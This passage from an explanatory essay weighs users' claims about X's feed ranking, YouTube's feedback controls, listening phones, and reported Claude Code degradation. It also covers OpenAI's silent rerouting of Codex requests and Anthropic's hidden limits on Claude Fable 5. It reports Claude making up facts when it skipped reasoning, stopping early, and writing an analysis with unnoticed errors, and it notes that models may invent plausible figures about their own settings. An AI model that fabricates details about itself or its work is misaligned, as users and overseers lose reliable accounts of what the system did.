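| From news organisations | 26.7 | 11.3 |
| From political activists | 21.5 | 27.3 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4 | 51.6 |

Ranking added two or three conservative posts and about one liberal post per hundred, but the participants' ranked feeds still contained nearly twice as much liberal content as conservative. A conservative who counted the posts in a ranked feed might conclude that X favoured liberals, while a liberal who compared the ranked and unranked feeds might conclude that it favoured conservatives. Both would have counted correctly, but only comparing the two feeds measures the effect of ranking.

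The much larger change was the loss of news. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an earlier comparison of users' feeds, also found that news outlets were far more dominant in the chronological version. The view counts suggest that X shows fewer posts with links, which may be part of the reason, since news outlets post a lot of links.

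Gauthier and colleagues also measured political opinions. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, about 25 percent of those assigned to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those assigned to the ranked feed were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The ranked feed did not significantly change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

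Turning the ranking off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it, probably because ranking had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they continued to see in the chronological feed. People who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the surveys did not measure. There were only about 1,200 of them, so the sizes of the effects on opinion are uncertain.

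Like Twitter's own experiment, this one can't show whether the tilt was intended. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so a system designed only to get reactions might have produced it. Huszár and colleagues found an advantage for the right two years before Musk bought the platform. Many people suspect him of tilting X to the right, and he may have increased that advantage, but neither experiment could show whether he did.

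*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) found a similar tilt using 120 sock-puppet accounts on X, run for six weeks around the 2024 American election. By default, X showed mostly right-leaning political content to accounts that followed nobody, so their preferences could not have caused the tilt. But popular posts may simply have leaned right during those weeks.

Before Germany's 2025 election, another team created two accounts that followed seven to nine politicians from each of eight parties. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reports that the feed showed posts from the left-wing populist BSW and the right-wing populist AfD more often than their share of posts would predict. In 2020, Huszár and colleagues had found relatively little amplification of Germany's far left and far right. X may have changed since then, but two test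 accounts that follow dozens of politicians also differ greatly from a random sample of German users.

### Did publishing the code help?

X published much of its ranking code in 2023 and released a major update in 2025. X said the first release would let outsiders "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". That ability would greatly help answer the question the experiments left open, since code can show a cause directly.

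For *A Code-Level Audit of X* (November 2026), Bekavac and Mayer tested how far an outsider could trace the decisions behind a finished feed. They followed each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code until they either found its source or reached something X hadn't released. They found 13 of these gaps, including missing models, services, lists of labels and settings. The parts that decide which posts X removes and how it ranks the rest were among the hardest to inspect. X had also given some of this work to its language model, Grok, without publishing the model's instructions or weights.

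Missing numbers can matter as much as missing code. A document released alongside the 2023 code said that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose the system predicts that a reader has a 10 percent chance of liking one post and a 0.1 percent chance of replying to it, and a 2 percent chance of liking a second post and a 0.5 percent chance of replying to that one. Counting only likes and replies, the first post scores 0.127 and the second scores 0.155, so the second ranks higher. If X lowered the weight of a reply to 10 without announcing it, the scores would become 0.11 and 0.07, and the first post would rank higher even though the published code could stay the same.

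The release did reveal parts of the design. X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts for each feed, and its code reduces the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The default multiplier is 0.75, but X can override it in the live system, so outsiders can't tell from the code how large the reduction actually is.

Published code can also mislead people. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings in old code that the 2025 system no longer used, so someone searching the files for a suspicious rule could find one that affected nobody. Outsiders also couldn't confirm that X was running the published code. EU law may let approved researchers see more of a platform's code, but to explain the political tilt they would also need the models, the current settings and a way to test changes to them.

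### Do YouTube's buttons work?

YouTube offers several ways to reject a recommendation, but many users complain that similar videos keep coming back. In *Does This Button Work?*, the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for a more open internet, tested this complaint with data from 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded their recommendations and added a "Stop recommending" button to each video.

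Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to groups that all used the same button in an extension. The button sent YouTube a different signal for each group, such as "Dislike" or "Don't recommend channel", and sent nothing for a control group. The test ran from December 2021 to June 2022 and covered more than half a billion recommendations, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022).

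YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, compared with a control group that sent no feedback. Removing the video from the user's watch history prevented 29 percent, "Dislike" 12 percent and "Not interested" 11 percent. After one volunteer rejected a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week, YouTube recommended a similar video whose title began "A Dad Ate 25".

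The random assignment makes this good evidence that the buttons have an effect and that the effect is often small. Volunteers for such a study may be unusually annoyed with YouTube, so the exact percentages might not hold for everyone.

According to the press report *The 'You' in YouTube matters very little*, YouTube objected that Mozilla had not taken account of how the controls work. The objection is reasonable for some of the buttons. Someone who rejects one video about bones may be tired of the whole subject or may only dislike that video, and YouTube can't tell which. If "Not interested" is meant to apply to a single video, recommending a similar one isn't a malfunction. But the volunteers had clicked a button labelled "Stop recommending", and few people would guess that a control with a name as broad as "Not interested" would do so little.

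A later audit found a much larger effect on YouTube's homepage. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used automated accounts that watched videos on an assigned topic until the homepage filled with more of them. Each account then tried one way of getting rid of the topic. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of the topic's homepage recommendations on average, but it had little effect on the recommendations shown beside a video as it plays.

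That distinction could reconcile the two results. The share of unwanted recommendations that appeared on the homepage is unknown, but if it were one in eight, for example, removing 88 percent of those and none of the others would cut the total by 11 percent, which is the reduction Mozilla measured. The automated accounts also clicked persistently and had only one interest to erase, while Mozilla's volunteers had years of viewing history. The complaint is right about some recommendations, but the buttons do have an effect.

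### Are phones listening?

Many people have seen an ad for a product after talking about it, and they often conclude that an app was listening through their phone's microphone. They usually suspect Facebook, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, denied the accusation before the US Senate in April 2018.

Coincidence alone would produce a lot of these stories. Suppose a person sees 100 ads a day, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching something they recently said aloud. They have a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one match in a year, and they will remember it better than the other ads. Advertisers can also learn a lot from people's searches, purchases and locations, so some matches aren't coincidences even if nobody is listening.

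The fear is still understandable, because phones have microphones, apps can use them, and companies collect a lot of data for advertising. Christo Wilson, who had earlier helped audit Uber's surge pricing, called it "probably a rational fear" in CyberWire's *Research Saturday 9.15.18* (2018).

*Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018) looked for secret recording in 17,260 Android apps from Google Play and three other app stores. The researchers examined the apps' code for ways to use the camera and microphone, then ran apps on test phones and searched the data those apps sent for images, sound and video.

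TechTarget reports that researchers found no app that secretly turned on the microphone and sent out the recording, but a few apps recorded video of the screen and sent it to other companies. Threatpost describes apps sharing screenshots and video in this way without users' knowledge. People who suspected apps of secretly listening through the microphone were therefore right that a few apps recorded covertly, but those apps recorded the screen.

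How much the missing audio proves depends on the test's power, meaning its chance of catching an app that listens. At 80 percent power, the test would miss both of two such apps only 4 percent of the time, so finding none would be strong evidence that there were at most one or two. At 20 percent, it would miss all of 13 such apps more than 5 percent of the time. The real power is unknown. An app might listen only after weeks of use, only in certain countries, or only when it heard a particular word. It might turn speech into text on the phone and send a few words, which would be much harder to spot than a sound file.

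The number of apps tested can also give false reassurance. The rumour is mostly about a few very popular apps, and finding 17,000 others innocent would reveal little about Facebook. The 2018 test did not cover iPhones or later versions of the apps. The results make it much less likely that widespread secret recording happens on Android, but no test of this kind can prove that it never happens.

Later marketing claims revived the suspicion. In December 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that the American company Cox Media Group was advertising a service called "Active Listening", which it claimed could target ads using conversations picked up by microphones in phones and other devices. After the report, Cox said it did not listen to conversations and used only aggregated, anonymous data from other firms. The following year, 404 Media published a sales presentation that made similar claims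 and named Google, Amazon and Facebook as partners. Google removed Cox from its partner programme, and Amazon denied having worked with Cox on the service.

The presentation is good evidence that the company wanted advertisers to believe it could listen, but much weaker evidence that it could, because a firm selling ads has a reason to exaggerate what it knows about people. The denial is also somewhat suspect, since it contradicts what the company had told customers. Neither the presentation nor the denial came with a recording of data leaving a phone, which an outsider would need to check the claim.

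Since 2020 on iPhones and 2021 on Android, the operating system has shown an indicator when an app is using the microphone. If the indicator lights up during a private conversation, the user has a specific complaint that others can investigate. If it stays off, that is evidence that ordinary apps weren't listening at that moment, provided Apple's and Google's software reports every use of the microphone.

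## Were Claude's users right that it had got worse?

Users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, complained in August 2025 and again in early 2026 that it had got worse. Anthropic's tests missed the problems at first, but the company later confirmed that bugs and badly chosen settings had given some people worse answers. Many users suspected Anthropic of secretly weakening Claude to save computing power, but nobody has shown that it did. The 2026 complaints began before any of the faults Anthropic admitted to, so those faults only partly explain them.

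Claude is a hosted model, meaning it runs on a company's servers and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API). Users can keep their prompts and the answers, but they can't see which server produced each answer.

### Three bugs at once

The first reports of worse answers came in early August 2025. Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual complaints until late in the month, when they became more frequent and persistent. Willison (2025), an independent developer who blogs about AI, observed on 30 August that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, but in this case Anthropic had just admitted that a faulty upgrade had degraded its Opus 4.1 model for 56.5 hours.

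That admission covered only part of the problem. In September, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three overlapping bugs, the first of which began almost three weeks before the faulty upgrade.

From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8 percent of requests for another model, Sonnet 4, to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. The routing was also "sticky", so after one request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon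 or Google were much less likely to be affected.

The second bug, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. A few people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got obvious errors in their code.

The third bug affected how Claude chooses each token, which is a word or part of a word. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks at random among the likely ones. On Google's chips, Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, but it sometimes dropped the most probable one. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault until Anthropic removed the workaround in late August. Whether the fault appeared depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once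 and fail the next time.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported, which made the failures harder to examine. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the routing change it had made that day.

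Anthropic also wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The routing change was meant to balance server load, so users who suspected a link between load and quality were partly right about the cause. But nothing in the postmortem suggests that Anthropic intended the result, and a bug that put Thai words into English answers is unlikely to have been a way to save money.

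### How an average hides a fault

A hypothetical example shows why a firm can miss a fault that is obvious to some of its users. Suppose Claude succeeds at 80 percent of requests on a good server and 50 percent on a bad one, and 0.8 percent of requests go to bad servers. The overall success rate falls from 80 percent to 79.76 percent. To detect this drop with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate in a two-sided test, Anthropic would need about 440,000 graded requests from before the fault and as many from after it. Anthropic handles plenty of requests, but a person or a program has to judge whether each answer succeeded.

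A user who is stuck on a bad server needs far less evidence. In 50 requests they would have about 25 successes instead of 40. A user on a good server has about a 1 in 480,000 chance of doing that badly, so among a million users only about two would by bad luck. If routing were completely sticky, 8,000 of the million would be on bad servers, and more than half of those would have 25 successes or fewer. A user who kept count and reported such a result would therefore almost certainly have found a real fault.

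Without stickiness, the same fault would be hard for anyone to notice, because someone who made 50 requests would usually have at most one sent to a bad server.

Anthropic could have found the fault easily if anyone had known in August that the type of server mattered. It would have needed only about 40 graded requests each from good and bad servers to detect a drop from 80 to 50 percent. Its records presumably showed which server had handled each request, because it later worked out what share had been misrouted.

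### What one engineer's logs recorded

The 2026 dispute was about Claude Code, in which Claude reads, edits and runs code on a developer's computer. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, complained on the program's public GitHub page that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". She said the decline began in February, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*.

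vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, a blog post that dates the complaint to 2 April, credits Laurenzo with the analysis behind it. But the full report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), is on the GitHub account benvanik, which belongs to her collaborator Ben Vanik. A note at the top explains that Claude produced it from "my extensive data", and the closing lines credit "Ben" with building the tools for the analysis. So the logs appear to be Vanik's, and Claude Opus 4.6 analysed them and wrote the text.

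The report used client-side records, because Claude Code saves a log of each session on the user's computer. It covered 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, containing 234,760 actions such as searching for something, reading a file or editing one. Claude had apparently begun to edit code after reading much less of it:

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to a file Claude had not recently read |
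|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

The report also estimated how much Claude was thinking. Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the logs originally included this text, but it began to disappear in early March and was gone by 12 March. Each block of thinking still had a signature, a string of characters attached to it. In 7,146 blocks with both, the lengths of the signature and the text had a correlation of 0.971, so the signature was a good guide to the length of the missing text. The median length of a block fell from about 2,200 characters before 9 February to 720 in late February, and was about 600 after 12 March.

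The report's summary linked the decline to the disappearance of the thinking text, noting that a complaint appeared on 8 March, the day the share of thinking that was hidden passed half. But the report's own figures suggest the decline began earlier. Thinking had shortened in February, when the text was still fully visible, and stayed about the same length after Anthropic hid it. Most of the fall in reads per edit also came in February.

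### Weaknesses in the analysis

Vanik's work changed along with Claude's behaviour. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in early March, spread over ten projects. Some jobs require more reading than others, so a new mix of work could have lowered the ratio even if Claude hadn't changed. The baseline was also small. The 72 edits to unread files were 6.2 percent of the total, so the first period had only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the period from 8 March.

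The weekly figures are another reason for doubt. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the first full week of February, and the report counts both as part of the good period. The ratio can therefore fall by about 70 percent without Vanik noticing any decline in Claude's work. The main evidence that Claude got worse is a later fall of about the same proportion, from 6.6 to 2.0.

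Claude also made errors that apparently nobody caught. The report counts 1,498 API requests from Vanik in February and 119,341 in March, an 80-fold rise that it attributes partly to Claude redoing bad work. But Vanik sent 5,608 prompts in February, and a prompt normally requires at least one request, so the February count must be badly incomplete. The report also emphasizes a 642 percent rise in Vanik's use of the word "simplest", but the published rates imply that he used it about four times before 8 March and 19 times after, in more than 500,000 words.

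Vanik had also written a script to catch Claude when it stopped early with phrases such as "should I continue?". It fired 173 times from 8 March on and never before that date. He added each phrase after seeing Claude use it, so the script may not have existed during the good period.

All the data came from one team doing unusually demanding work, and Vanik says Claude had deleted the January logs that held most of his work. The estimate of thinking length is the most useful part of the report, since it depends less on his opinion of Claude. It shows that something changed in February, but not that the code got worse as a result.

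### What Anthropic said first

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, replied on GitHub on 6 April and posted the same reply on Hacker News, a programmers' forum. He said that hiding the thinking changed only what users saw, not how much Claude thought.

But Cherny named two other changes that could have shortened Claude's thinking. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic made adaptive thinking the default, so the model varied how long it thought instead of working to a fixed budget. On 3 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers, to medium. Cherny said medium suited most users and explained how to reverse both changes.

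Anthropic closed the complaint. Cherny called it "a fairly clear default effort issue", but several people replied that they had been using high effort all along. One user, JamesSwift, sent him the identifiers of five conversations.

Anthropic's server-side records showed that every request in those conversations had used high effort, so the new default wasn't the cause. They also showed that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested switching it off. JamesSwift did so and reported similarly poor results.

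JamesSwift and Anthropic made better use of the telemetry together than either had alone. Anthropic had a record of how much Claude had thought before each answer, but didn't know which answers to check until JamesSwift, who didn't have that record, pointed out the wrong ones. However, JamesSwift had picked these conversations because they went badly. To learn whether skipping the reasoning causes Claude to make things up, Anthropic would also need to know how often Claude skips the reasoning and gets the answer right.

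### The three changes Anthropic admitted to

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. Of these, Cherny had named only the first, and the date differs by a day.

| In force | What Anthropic did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lowered the default effort from high to medium | Faster answers, but users found Claude less intelligent |
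| 26 March to 10 April | Tried to clear old thinking once from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn | Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and probably used up subscription limits faster |
| 16 to 20 April | Added an instruction to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 at the end | Worse code, with a 3 percent drop on one evaluation |

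The second change did the most obvious damage to long sessions. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so at each step the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. After a session had been idle for an hour, the bug repeatedly discarded all but the latest block of reasoning, and Claude kept working with less and less of that record.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' everyday use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Many employees used a version meant for testing new features, not the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed thinking, which suppressed the bug in most sessions even when staff tested external versions. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews,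 and tests were unlikely to include a session resumed after an hour's break. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3 percent drop only when it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. It said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples had made it possible to find and fix the problems.

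### Who was right about what

The users were right that Claude Code had got worse for some of them. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", and that the fault was in the harness, not in the models. Anthropic says developers who used Claude directly through the API were unaffected, which fits that explanation.

It is unclear how much worse Claude got. The 3 percent figure covers one evaluation and one change, which lasted four days. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). That single figure drew on defects, security issues and completed tasks, so it is hard to interpret.

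A week before the postmortem, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned another theory, that people had got used to Claude and were noticing its flaws more. Rising standards probably added to the complaints, as they seem to have done among Chatbot Arena voters, but they can't have caused a bug that deleted Claude's reasoning.

One of the most popular pieces of evidence was wrong. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, posted that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 percent, and called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model (gamers' slang for weakening something). VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* reports that the post spread widely. Critics pointed out that the two tests were of different sizes and that results on the same tasks had barely changed (Okoth, 2026, *Viral BridgeBench Post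 Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'*). By Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was in force on 12 April, though people who hadn't updated Claude Code could still have had the bug.

The users had weaker evidence about the cause, but Anthropic's explanation is incomplete too. None of the three changes can explain what Vanik's logs recorded in February, because the earliest began on 4 March. Even from 8 to 23 March, the period he calls degraded in his report, the lower default effort was the only one of the three in effect. According to vibecodehq, Laurenzo said her team had tried different effort settings, but Claude still tended to take the easiest path. JamesSwift, who used high effort, first noticed a glaring error on 20 March, six days before the bug began deleting reasoning.

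Adaptive thinking fits the February dates much better. Anthropic introduced it on 9 February, the day after the report's baseline for thinking length ended, and the median length then fell by two-thirds. Letting a model decide how long to think could easily shorten its thinking. But Cherny had said that adaptive thinking tended to work better than fixed budgets, and the postmortem doesn't list it as a fault.

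Cherny dated the launch of Opus 4.6 to 9 February as well, so the earliest logs presumably came from an older model, although the report attributes them all to Opus 4.6. Some of the apparent decline may therefore have been a difference between two models. A Hacker News user gave the same task to Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and found the newer model slower and its plan unusable, but a single task is weak evidence.

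Vanik's team could have tested adaptive thinking by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to leave it on. If switching it off raised the success rate from 70 to 80 percent, about 290 tasks with each setting would be enough to detect the difference with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The team sent more than 5,000 prompts a month, so the test would probably not have taken long.

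The theory of secret throttling rested partly on Anthropic having a motive. The company told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours", and less thinking uses less computing power. As with Uber and low batteries, having a motive doesn't prove that the company acted on it.

The most direct evidence was in Vanik's report, which compared the length of Claude's thinking at different hours of the day. Before 8 March, the median length was 2.6 times as high in the top hour as in the bottom one. Afterwards the ratio was 8.8, which the report took as a sign that Anthropic was rationing thinking when its servers were busy. But the top hour, 1 a.m., contained only 13 blocks of thinking, and the next highest, 6 a.m., only 50. Without those two hours the ratio is again about 2.6. Thinking was also shorter on average outside working hours, although users had suspected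 that US business hours were the worst.

Anthropic said in April that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is true only if a model's default settings don't count as part of the model. Anthropic lowered the default effort on purpose, after its tests showed that on most tasks medium effort was much faster and gave slightly worse results. It said it did this because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. That is believable, but Anthropic may also have wanted to save computing power.

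Anthropic told users about that change in a message in Claude Code, and later versions displayed the current setting more clearly. Most people kept the medium setting anyway. But one Hacker News user learned of the change only after the quality of Claude's work "nosedived", and spent perhaps a day repairing the damage. Anthropic couldn't have warned users about the bug that deleted reasoning, because it didn't know the bug existed. The bug was active on 6 April, when Cherny was explaining to users how to change their settings.

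## Have AI firms switched or weakened models without telling users?

AI firms switched or weakened models without telling users at least twice in 2026. OpenAI sent some requests meant for its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to an older model before all its apps could notify users of the switch. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with limits, invisible to users, on certain work. Both firms gave safety as a reason. The evidence behind complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 is much weaker.

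### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In 2023 many people complained that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had become less intelligent. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice-president, denied it and suggested that people were noticing more flaws because they were using the model more. A few days later Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy in judging whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52 to 10 percent.

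Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tested numbers that weren't prime, the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version almost none. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100 percent on a list of primes and one that never does scores zero, but both would score 50 percent if half the numbers weren't prime. It appears that both versions of GPT-4 were guessing, and only their usual guess had changed.

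Fewer programs ran in June because the June version put formatting marks around its code. These marks display the code neatly in a chat window but cause an error if someone runs them along with the program. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had not removed the marks or checked whether the programs solved the problems. When they removed the marks in a later version of the paper, more of the June programs ran than of the March ones.

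Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model's behaviour can change without the model losing any ability. Such a change can still do harm, since a business that fed code written by GPT-4 straight into another program would have found its product broken. But the comparison was poor evidence that GPT-4 had become less intelligent, and it was no evidence of a secret switch, because OpenAI had announced and dated both versions.

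### The model name in a Codex log

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, which announced a scheme to give security professionals fuller use of its models after they prove who they are. OpenAI wrote that automated monitors would look for suspicious activity and that developers doing security work "may be impacted", but did not explain that they could be switched to a different model.

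A week later, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, complained on Hacker News (*Ask HN*, 2026). They had been using GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning, and in the afternoon it became much slower and felt very different. They switched on detailed logging and found a response, completed at 20:41 UTC on 12 February, with "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field.

User complaints rarely come with evidence this good. The user suspected a different model and then checked a record that could have proved them wrong. The log was on their own computer, but the model name in it came from OpenAI's servers, so it was close to an admission. If the log had named GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have been weaker evidence against a switch than this was for one, because a firm hiding a substitution could report the expected name.

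The user's impression of speed would not have been enough to tell which model was responding. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user complained that the new model was about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex. Someone who had read that post might have taken slow responses as a sign that they were getting the new model.

OpenAI confirmed the rerouting and explained it in *Cyber Safety*, a page for Codex users. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous abilities. As a precaution, OpenAI used automated classifiers to detect suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. Some of the checks applied to whole accounts, so users could lose the newer model even for ordinary programming.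 They could regain access by verifying their identity.

OpenAI's offer to restore access to users who verified their identity counts against the theory that it was saving money, since identity checks would be an odd way to do so. But verification may not always have worked, as the Hacker News user later wrote that the rerouting had returned even though they had verified their identity.

OpenAI expected the measure to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and acknowledged that it might flag legitimate work. A bug reportedly caused some accounts to be flagged wrongly. Even without a bug, a measure that affects little traffic can affect mostly innocent people. Suppose one account in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 90 percent of the dangerous accounts but also flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag 900 dangerous accounts and 9,990 harmless ones in a million. About 1 percent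 of all accounts would be flagged, and 92 percent of those would be harmless.

When OpenAI wrote its explanation, only an early test version of Codex's command-line program told users that it had rerouted a request. The company promised to add the message to its other apps within days. OpenAI already had a more open method for businesses using the API, which made it clear when the model they asked for hadn't answered. According to a passage from OpenAI that a user quoted on the forum, these businesses would get an error with the code "cyber_policy" if OpenAI revoked their access.

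According to the blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), by the end of April both a notice and the model field showed when rerouting happened. The post also mentions dozens of reports of false alarms on Codex's GitHub page. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed the procedure for some models. It now tells Codex users when a request needs additional safety checks and lets them wait or retry with Luna, a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promises that Codex will not silently switch models "through this control". The promise covers only that control, but a user could use a log like the one from February to show that it had been broken.

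The new checks can still cause puzzling slowdowns. If an account has recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems consider risky, the checks may temporarily apply to everything the user asks GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, two of the affected models, including questions unrelated to security or biology.

### A hidden number in GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, users of GPT-5.6 Sol alleged that OpenAI had cut a hidden reasoning setting from 960 to 128. OpenAI reportedly explained this as an experiment. If that is right, two people could have had different settings on the same day and both accurately described what they got.

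The number is weak evidence if it came from asking the model. A language model can read the text in its conversation, including hidden instructions from the firm, and may repeat a setting that appears there. It generally can't inspect the servers it runs on. If the setting isn't in the text, the model may still produce a plausible number, especially if the question suggests one.

Agreement between users is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose ten people ask in separate conversations, without mentioning a number, and all get 128. If the model gives 128 in only 10 percent of made-up answers, ten matches would be almost impossible by chance. If it gives 128 in 95 percent of them, all ten would match about 60 percent of the time. Models do produce some numbers more often than others, so an investigator would need to know how often this one gives 128 when making up an answer before treating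 agreement as proof.

A better check would be for users to set the reasoning effort to low in some conversations and high in others, then ask for the hidden number in the same words each time. If the number changed with the setting, it would probably be real. If it stayed at 128 at both settings, it could be made up, or it could be a real value that the setting didn't affect.

Even a real drop from 960 to 128 would not necessarily mean 87 percent less thinking. If the number were a ceiling, questions that never needed more than 128 units would get as much thought as before, but answers to harder questions might get much worse. If it were a target, the change could affect more questions. Users would need to compare answers under both settings to find out whether they got worse.

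An announced change in August could have caused similar confusion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol with an effort slider but kept the July version in Codex. For a time, two different models had the same name. A subscriber could have correctly noticed that Sol behaved differently in the two products but wrongly concluded that OpenAI had changed it secretly.

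### Did OpenAI downgrade GPT-6 Astra?

Complaints about GPT-6 Astra began within days of its release in September 2026. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reported that early praise had turned into complaints about the model's falling intelligence, and that Chinese-speaking users seemed worst affected. Many said OpenAI had routed them to low-end models, while users elsewhere had trouble connecting. The article blamed a shortage of computing power but gave no measurements and quoted no statement from OpenAI.

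Trouble connecting is some evidence that the servers were busy, but not much evidence that OpenAI responded by substituting weaker models, since a firm can also let people wait. OpenAI has not officially offered ChatGPT in mainland China, so some people there buy access through resellers, who could also swap the model without OpenAI's involvement.

The 快科技 article recommended a web page that set the model three random challenges and used the answers to guess which model had produced them. The method is sound in principle, because different models tend to favor different numbers when asked for random ones. But the article gave no false-alarm rate. With thousands of people trying the page, even rare errors would give some of them what looked like proof of a downgrade, which they could then post. A change in hidden instructions might also alter a model's choice of numbers even if OpenAI had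 not replaced the model.

On 15 September OpenAI released a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex app, and some users said it reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. If they were right, part of the fault may have been in the app rather than the model. But people expect an improvement after installing a fix, and that may have influenced what they reported. These reports don't establish whether OpenAI served some users a weaker model. A log containing another model's name, like the one from February, would be much better evidence.

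### The limits that Fable's users could not see

Such a log would not have helped with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card describing its abilities, risks and safeguards. Some of Fable's restrictions were visible. On subjects such as cybersecurity, it handed flagged requests to a weaker model and told the user. But for requests about developing the most advanced AI models, the safeguards "will not be visible to the user", according to the original card, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective at the task.

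Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described the original arrangement as a switch to a less capable model, but the card had ruled that out. An accurate log would name the other model after a switch, but here it would have named Fable 5, because Fable 5 was answering.

The answers would not have made the cause obvious either. According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early prototypes of the limits caused repeated reasoning failures. If such a version had reached users, they might well have blamed a bug like those of the previous spring.

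Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. As with Claude's bugs, the average is misleading. If the affected organisations sent 0.1 percent of all traffic and accounted for all the limited requests, Anthropic would have weakened 30 percent of their answers.

### The case for secrecy, and against it

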